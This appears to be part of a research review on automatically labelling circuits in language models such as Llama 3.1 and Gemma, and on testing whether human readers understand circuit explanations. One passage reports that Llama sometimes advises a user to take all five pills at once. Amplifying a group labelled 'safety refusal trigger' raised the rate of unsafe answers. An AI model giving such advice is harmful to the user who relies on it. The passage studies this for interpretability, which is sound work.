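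Arora and colleagues used simulation to score an expert's and language models' descriptions of eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For what activates a group, predictions from the descriptions correlated with the measurements at 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the models. For what a group promotes, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.81. But the models' figures are for the best of 20 candidates, chosen by the same score that the table reports. The expert's figures would probably also be higher if they were for the best of 20 versions.

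A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. If a group raises the scores of three words by 10, 4 and 2, predictions of 5, 2 and 1 correlate perfectly with the actual effects. ADAG rescales each group's largest effect on the output to 10 before the model writes its description, so a weak group and a strong one can receive identical descriptions.

All of these scores measure whether a description lets a language model pick out the right features, passages or words. A label that fails this test is unlikely to help anybody. But a person who passed it might still be unable to say how the features work together, and the reader in these tests was always a model. Birardi and Paulo also cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that similar scores for single features can be about as high in a network with random weights as in a trained one.

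### Coherent groups that explain little

Patel and colleagues also ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems. The pipeline's labels showed neither the path for the last digit nor the paths for the rough size of the answer. For 114 + 405, some groups had names such as "plus sign" and "digit 1/4", and others had vague or odd names such as "digits and currency".

A language model classified the names of all 1,885 groups from these graphs. It classified 65% as being about digits or symbols on the page, 29% as being about pushing the output towards a number, and only 12 names (under 1%) as being about a step in the arithmetic. Yet the groups scored 87% on feature detection, higher than the groups people made for the other prompts. Someone who saw only that score could conclude that the pipeline had explained addition.

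ADAG did better here, perhaps because it uses different evidence. Patel and colleagues' descriptions rely on passages of ordinary text, which had already misled Ameisen and colleagues about some addition features. ADAG compared neurons on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and produced labels such as "sums near 42" and "first operand echo". These labels suggest what each group of neurons responds to, but for 18 + 24, switching off or doubling any one group left 42 as the most likely answer.

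The two-step questions about capitals suit Patel and colleagues' approach better, because each step is a named thing. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. In two of the other three, the graph contained the right features but the pipeline didn't group them. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

A language model that reads the prompt could guess "Texas" without using the features, so the name alone is weak evidence that the pipeline found the right ones. The model is instructed to take names from the descriptions instead of the prompt, but nothing enforces this. Patel and colleagues got better evidence by switching these groups off.

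### Checking a label by changing the model

Birardi and Paulo test their labelled groups on the model. They suppress the features labelled with one state, amplify those labelled with another, and see whether the answer changes to the second state's capital. For the Dallas graph, they could compare their groups with a public set made by a person. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" starting from each of the 49 other states.

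| Features amplified in the Dallas graph | Starting states that changed to "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 |
| Human groups with their labels shuffled | 0 of 49 |
| The most influential features, without labels | at most 6 of 49 |

The shuffled labels are the most useful comparison. The features are the same, but their names no longer match what they do, so the researchers amplify the wrong ones for each swap and the answer never changes. The human-made groups also needed only about 4 features per swap, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups, so a person checking the features behind a label would have much less to read.

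Across all pairs of states, the swaps worked 73% of the time, compared with 1% for random features and 4% for unlabelled features with the same total influence. But the 73% counts a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups works, after a search for the best strength. With just the state and capital groups at one fixed strength, the swaps worked 44% of the time. Swaps involving the painters of famous paintings worked only 19% of the time, even with the full search. The successful swaps also typically added several times the features' usual activity, so they show what a group can make the model do, which may be more than the group does on an ordinary prompt.

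### Labels that misstate what a group does

Tests of this kind also reveal wrong labels. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user has forgotten which pill to take next. Llama sometimes responds with dangerous advice, such as taking all five pills at once. They traced about 150 rewordings of the prompt, and ADAG sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then switched each group off or doubled it, collected 50 answers each time, and had another model judge whether each answer was unsafe. With no group changed, 28% of the answers were unsafe.

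The table combines two of these results with two of Birardi and Paulo's failed swaps.

| Label | Change | What a reader would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safety refusal trigger" | doubled | fewer unsafe answers | unsafe answers rose from 28% to 66% |
| "medication safety deflection" | switched off | more unsafe answers | unsafe answers fell from 28% to 0% |
| company groups for Oculus | amplified in a question about who founded the company behind Windows | the founder of Oculus | the model named the Rift, an Oculus product |
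| groups for Kansas | amplified in a question about a capital | "Topeka" | the model named Hutchinson, another city in Kansas |

Part of the rise in unsafe answers from doubling the "safety refusal trigger" group may come from disturbing the model, since doubling 17 of the 20 groups made such answers more common, and 24% of the answers with this group doubled were incoherent. However, only one other group raised the rate of unsafe answers further when doubled. Across the rewordings, prompts where this group contributed more also tended to get more unsafe answers, so two kinds of evidence conflict with the label. Birardi and Paulo call their explanations of individual failures hypotheses, including their suggestion that the features labelled as a company really represent its products.

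Some generated descriptions contain obvious errors. ADAG's input description for a group about North Carolina begins with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader", and the one for Dallas and Texas lists "hard drinks" among its examples of places. Both descriptions had higher simulation scores than the other candidates. The condensed labels read much better, which makes the problem harder to notice. They also vary within the paper. One group is "small state names" in one table and "Delaware Wyoming" in another, and a group about pills is "urgent medication reminders" in a table and "medical pronouns" in the text. Arora and colleagues think the pills group probably handles following instructions in general, which neither label suggests.

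### From a group to a label

A label has to stand for every feature in a group and every situation in which the group is active. ADAG's "sums near 42" fairly describes what the group does on 18 + 24, but the group is also active when the sum is near 140. One feature that Patel and colleagues describe for the Dallas prompt responds to "capital" in texts about finance. Their instructions put features for a different sense of a word into a group with a name like "capital (general)", and few readers would guess that "general" means "about money".

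Labels can also hide differences in importance. The table shows what happened to the answer to the Dallas question when Arora and colleagues switched off ADAG's groups one at a time.

| Group switched off | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| None | 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | 0.2% or less |
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% |
| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% |
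| Any of 21 other groups | 94.1% to 96.9% |

The labels "capital city first token" and "capital city initiation" sound like the same thing, but the model's answer depends almost entirely on one and only slightly on the other. A reader can't tell which from the labels alone. This is fairly easy to fix, because a graph viewer can show the list of features and the measured effect when the reader clicks on a label.

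### From a graph to a paragraph

None of the three systems writes a connected account of a circuit. They stop at labelled groups, which a person or another language model could then turn into sentences. From ADAG's labels, somebody might write:

> The model recognises that Dallas is in Texas. It then looks for the first word of a capital city, and it answers "Austin".

Both groups mentioned here matter, and their labels are reasonable. But "Austin" remains the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, though the paragraph makes that group sound indispensable. The word "then" implies an order that isn't in the labels. The paragraph also omits every suppressing group, although 11 of the 25 groups that Arora and colleagues tested on this question have labels beginning with "not". Omitting most of them is sensible because they barely change the answer, but readers can't tell from the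 paragraph that they were left out. The diagram shows many of them.

ADAG's diagram of the Dallas circuit keeps the 50 strongest connections between groups. Describing each in ten words would take 500 words, and readers would have to search through the resulting list. A shorter paragraph has to select some connections, and the writer needs evidence about each one. The tests described above change whole groups, so they give better evidence of what a group does than of which group acts on which.

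Labels can also lead readers to a more interesting explanation than the evidence supports. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia. A language model read the labels and rated how surprising each graph was, and the researchers reviewed the top ten and found two interesting. In one, the prompt describes a highway that begins to follow "the North", and Gemma continues with "Fork". Groups of features about rivers are active, although the prompt never mentions water, and Gemma goes on to write "of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the river features reflect planning ahead, but the features could also be helping to produce "Fork", because "North Fork" is a common kind of river name. Switching them off and checking whether Gemma still writes "Fork" or "River" would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers report no such test on this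 prompt.

Arora and colleagues mention another approach, in which researchers train one language model to translate a second model's internal activity directly into sentences. This would avoid the awkward step of turning a graph into a paragraph, but a reader who doubted a sentence would have no arrow or group to check it against.

Another problem is that a language model writing about the Dallas circuit has already learned the geography, so it could produce a convincing account of Dallas, Texas and Austin from the labels alone. One test is to give it the same labels with the arrows rearranged. If it writes the same paragraph, it did not use the arrows.

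## Testing whether readers understand a circuit explanation

Asking readers to rate their own understanding is the easiest way to test a circuit explanation, but people tend to overrate how well they understand mechanisms. Someone who reads a clear paragraph about the Dallas circuit, or looks at a tidy diagram of it, may feel that they understand how the model answers when they don't.

### Why readers overrate what they know

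In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own knowledge of everyday devices. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
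3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports the same illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct components.

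One proposed reason people overestimate their understanding of a system is that they can name its main parts. A circuit figure with six labelled boxes seems likely to encourage this mistake. The wording of the question may also matter. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. Similarly, a reader who knows little about the circuit might rate their understanding highly because they understand the task, which requires the model to find a state and then its capital.

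Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. A table shaded each fact about the borrower red or blue to show how far it had raised or lowered the prediction. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online, and they rated their understanding out of 7 at several points.

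| When they gave the rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the AI's output eight times | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the supervised group predicted 2.85 of the 8 outputs correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Yet taking the test did not reliably lower confidence. The online group's average rating barely moved until they saw their scores, so people can do badly on a test of a mechanism without noticing. Every participant had explanations before the test, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved the predictions.

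Readers' ratings are still worth collecting, because a reader who is confident and wrong may do more harm than one who knows they don't understand. But researchers need to separately measure what readers can do.

### Questions that test understanding

A common measure is *simulatability*, which is how well a reader given an explanation can predict what the system will do on new or altered inputs. It is one of several possible tests, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

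| Task | Example for the Dallas circuit | How a reader could succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the explanation | Which groups feed *say Austin*? | Remember the words or the picture |
| Predict the output for a new input | How will the model complete the same sentence about Oakland? | Know that Sacramento is California's capital |
| Predict the effect of an intervention | If researchers suppress *capital*, will *Texas* weaken? | Trace the arrows without knowing what they stand for |
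| Spot a false explanation | Does this experimental result fit the diagram? | Notice that the explanation sounds odd |
| Repair a fault | The model answered "Houston". Which group would you change? | Try one change after another |

Asking readers to predict a model's outputs is a poor test of understanding when the model is usually right, because they can predict correctly just by working out the right answer. Researchers can reduce this problem by including inputs that the model gets wrong. Even then, two different mechanisms could produce the same outputs, so a reader with the wrong mechanism in mind would still get full marks.

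Questions about interventions can distinguish such mechanisms, much as Mayer's transfer questions do for pumps and brakes. However, a wrong answer could result from a flaw in the explanation. For example, when researchers suppressed the 9 in 36 + 59, the model answered 91. A reader who predicted 92 would still have understood the simple account of addition. Researchers should therefore mark each answer twice, against what the explanation implies and against what the model did.

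Readers without evidence can only judge whether an explanation sounds plausible, so a false one is hard to detect. If someone redraws the Dallas diagram so that *Dallas* feeds *say a capital* instead of *Texas*, a newcomer has little reason to object, because Dallas is a city and so are capitals. The test needs to include evidence, such as the finding that suppressing *Dallas* left *say a capital* mostly unchanged, and check whether the newcomer notices that it conflicts with the diagram.

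Repairing a fault is the most demanding task because the reader has to work back from a symptom and choose an action. Researchers can score a repair by applying it to the model, but one correct answer doesn't show that the fault is fixed. If the model had answered "Houston", strengthening *say Austin* could correct the answer without fixing the capital-naming branch. Researchers could catch this with a second prompt about Oakland, where the same change might make the model say "Austin" again. Repairs also take a long time, so each reader can attempt only a few, and the resulting scores are not very precise.

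### What human studies of AI explanations have found

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output, with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network judged whether movie reviews were positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on other inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In a second kind of test, they saw a model's output for one input and predicted its output for an edited version.

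The study tested five kinds of explanation. *LIME* lists the words or facts that counted most, with their weights. *Anchor* gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction. The *prototype* method shows the most similar known example, and the *decision boundary* method shows a series of edits that would change the prediction. The fifth combined the other four. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after students saw the explanations. The two pairs of columns group the same answers in different ways.

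| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The 95% margins of error range from about ±8 to ±13 points, so only the 11.3-point and 9.5-point changes are statistically distinguishable from no change. About one in 20 comparisons would pass that test by chance, and neither result would survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The students rated the combined explanation among the best, although it did not clearly help them. In general, their ratings did not predict which explanations helped them with edited inputs.

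Only 39 completed or partly completed tests cover the ten combinations of data and explanation, so each estimate depends on a handful of people. Everyone also made predictions without explanations first, so practice could have raised their later scores, while tiredness or forgetting could have lowered them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand (2021)* reports that Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble retaining what they had learned, so its own experiment alternates between training and testing.

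In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided practice effects by giving each person only one kind of explanation. They recruited 1,150 people online and ended up with 30 in each condition. The participants watched an image classifier sort pictures into two classes and tried to learn its rule. Most of them also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to the classifier. The participants then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures, without heatmaps.

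One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, independently of the classifier. The second group matters because coloured patches might improve people's performance simply by making them look harder at the picture. The percentages below are averages over three rounds of training and testing.

| Classifier's task | No heatmap | Irrelevant heatmap | Best of six real methods |
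|---|---|---|---|
| Tell huskies from wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Tell two kinds of leaf apart | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Sort everyday photographs, half of them misclassified | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

Heatmaps helped most with huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background instead of the animal. A patch of colour on the snow shows this immediately. Heatmaps didn't help with the photographs, perhaps because showing which part of a picture a classifier used doesn't explain how it used that part. The best method differed between tasks, so the last column slightly overstates how well any single method works.

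Colin and colleagues also found that *faithfulness* scores, which measure how much the classifier's confidence drops when the highlighted parts are removed, did not predict which heatmaps would help people. A pruned circuit's completeness score may therefore also be a poor predictor of whether people can use the circuit.

Recent work has not settled the matter. *Explaining AI Without Code (2026)* describes a study of explanations in DashAI, a tool for training models without programming. Ten novices and ten experts saw three explanations, either one after another or together, and rated their usability and satisfaction. Each combination of expertise and presentation had only five people, so comparing two of these groups would reliably detect only a difference of at least about two standard deviations. Satisfaction ratings also have the weaknesses of any self-report.

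*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow (2025)*, a review, describes a study with more than 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even incorrect ones. People working with the AI still did better than the AI alone. According to the review, results often differ between measures such as trust, understanding and performance. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI (2022)* surveyed 97 studies with human participants and found that they used hardly any findings from cognitive or social science.

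Hase and Bansal, like Colin and colleagues, explained which parts of an input mattered, or how changing it would alter the output. Neither group explained the steps inside a network or compared a diagram with a paragraph containing the same facts. The automatic systems for labelling circuits do cover those steps, but the scores Patel and colleagues report for their labels come from language models, not human readers.

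### Comparing a graph, prose and both

A direct comparison needs three groups of readers, one given the circuit as a graph, one as prose and one as both. The hardest part is making sure the graph and the prose contain the same information. For each circuit, one researcher could list the facts, including the size of each contribution and how the inputs combine. A second would draw these facts as a graph and a third would write them as prose, both using the same names. Other people would then try to rebuild the list from one version or the other, and the researchers would revise the graph or the prose for any circuit where the rebuilt lists differed.

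They would also need about two dozen circuits of different kinds. Each reader would work through six of them, chosen at random:

1. Everybody reads the same short introduction to features, groups and arrows, and passes a quiz on it.
2. The reader studies a circuit for five minutes in their assigned format, and rates how well they understand it.
3. With the explanation still on the screen, they answer four questions about interventions. Each question has two possible answers, such as whether the probability of "Austin" would rise or fall.
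4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other circuits. Four of the six explanations are accurate, one has some arrows rearranged, and one is missing, so that the reader sees only the prompt and the model's answer.
5. At the end, they see one new experimental result for each explained circuit and decide whether it fits the explanation.
6. Two weeks later, they answer new questions about the accurately explained circuits without seeing the explanations.

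The explanation stays on the screen in step 3 because people who use circuit diagrams normally have them to hand. This doesn't give away the answers as long as the people who write the explanations never see the results of the interventions in the questions. Researchers can get the correct answers by running each intervention on the model. Prompts that the model originally got wrong may be a useful source of questions, because readers can't work out what the model does on them from geography alone. Patel and colleagues' interventions on groups such as *Texas* had the expected effect even on these prompts.

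Giving some people rearranged arrows and others no explanation also tests the questions. If people do equally well with the accurate and the rearranged arrows, they must be answering from general knowledge. If people with no explanation score well above 50%, the questions are too easy to guess. Researchers should tell participants at the start that some explanations are wrong, and at the end which ones were.

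Equal time also has a drawback, because readers given both formats have to divide their five minutes between them, and much of what they read second will repeat what they read first. This is a fair test of whether to publish both when readers are busy, but testing a page where the graph shows the connections and the prose adds only what the graph leaves out would need a fourth group.

The researchers should run the experiment with both novices and interpretability researchers, randomly assigning people within each group to a format. Supervised sessions would probably be better than online ones. Chromik and colleagues' supervised participants spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, while their online participants spent 3.8 minutes. Online participants could also paste the questions into an AI assistant.

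### How many readers the experiment needs

Suppose that 60% of prose readers and 70% of graph readers would answer a question correctly, and that each reader answers only one. The usual standards are a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real one. These standards correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of readers per group:

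$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.45}{0.01} \approx 353$$

So each group needs about 350 readers, or about 1,050 in total, because a gap of 10 percentage points here is only about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the experiments on pumps and brakes had far fewer readers. Gaviria and Corredor cite a calculation that 64 people per group are enough to detect the illusion of explanatory depth, but that effect is more than twice as large.

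Asking each reader several questions reduces the number of readers, but not in proportion. Someone who answers one question correctly is more likely to get the next one right too, so a second answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from somebody new. If $m$ is the number of questions and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the requirement becomes

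$$n_m = 353 \times \frac{1 + (m - 1)\rho}{m}$$

| Questions per reader | Readers per group if $\rho$ = 0.1 | Readers per group if $\rho$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 4 | 115 | 168 |
| 8 | 75 | 137 |
| 16 | 55 | 121 |

The design above has 16 questions about accurately explained circuits, so it would need between 55 and 121 readers per group, depending on the correlation. The correlations used here are guesses, and a small pilot study would give a better estimate. If the correlation is 0.3, going from 8 questions to 16 reduces the number of readers needed by only 16 per group, and fatigue from the extra questions might cancel out that gain.

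The formula treats the circuits as fixed, but researchers want conclusions about circuits in general. Suppose the graph's advantage averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between circuits. If the experiment used only six circuits, the choice of circuits alone would make the average uncertain by about 8 points either way, however many people took part. With 24 circuits, the uncertainty would be about 4 points. Each reader should therefore see a random selection from a larger set. The analysis should allow for differences between circuits as well as between people, as Gaviria and Corredor did for their topics when they checked their sample size by simulation.

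Three groups also allow three comparisons. Dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the number of readers needed by about a third, from 55 per group to about 75 in the most favourable case with 16 questions. If a quarter of the readers don't come back for the retest, the researchers need to start with about 100 per group.

That is manageable for novices, but 300 interpretability researchers would be very hard to recruit. With 30 per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points, though it might still reveal a strong expertise reversal. If graphs help novices by 10 points and hurt researchers by 10, the contrast between the two populations is 20 points, and detecting it takes about half as many people per group as detecting a 10-point gap between two formats. If graphs instead make no difference to researchers, the contrast is only 10 points, and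 detecting it takes about twice as many people per group as detecting that gap.

Researchers could use a program to find bad questions before recruiting participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation (2022)* describes programs trained to do the same task as a study's participants. The programs did better with explanations that helped people than with those that did not. For circuits, researchers could give a language model the questions without any explanation and drop those it answers correctly, since many readers could probably guess them too. But a program that receives a graph as a list of connections doesn't have to follow crossing lines, so researchers still need human readers to test whether the drawing is easier to use than the paragraph.
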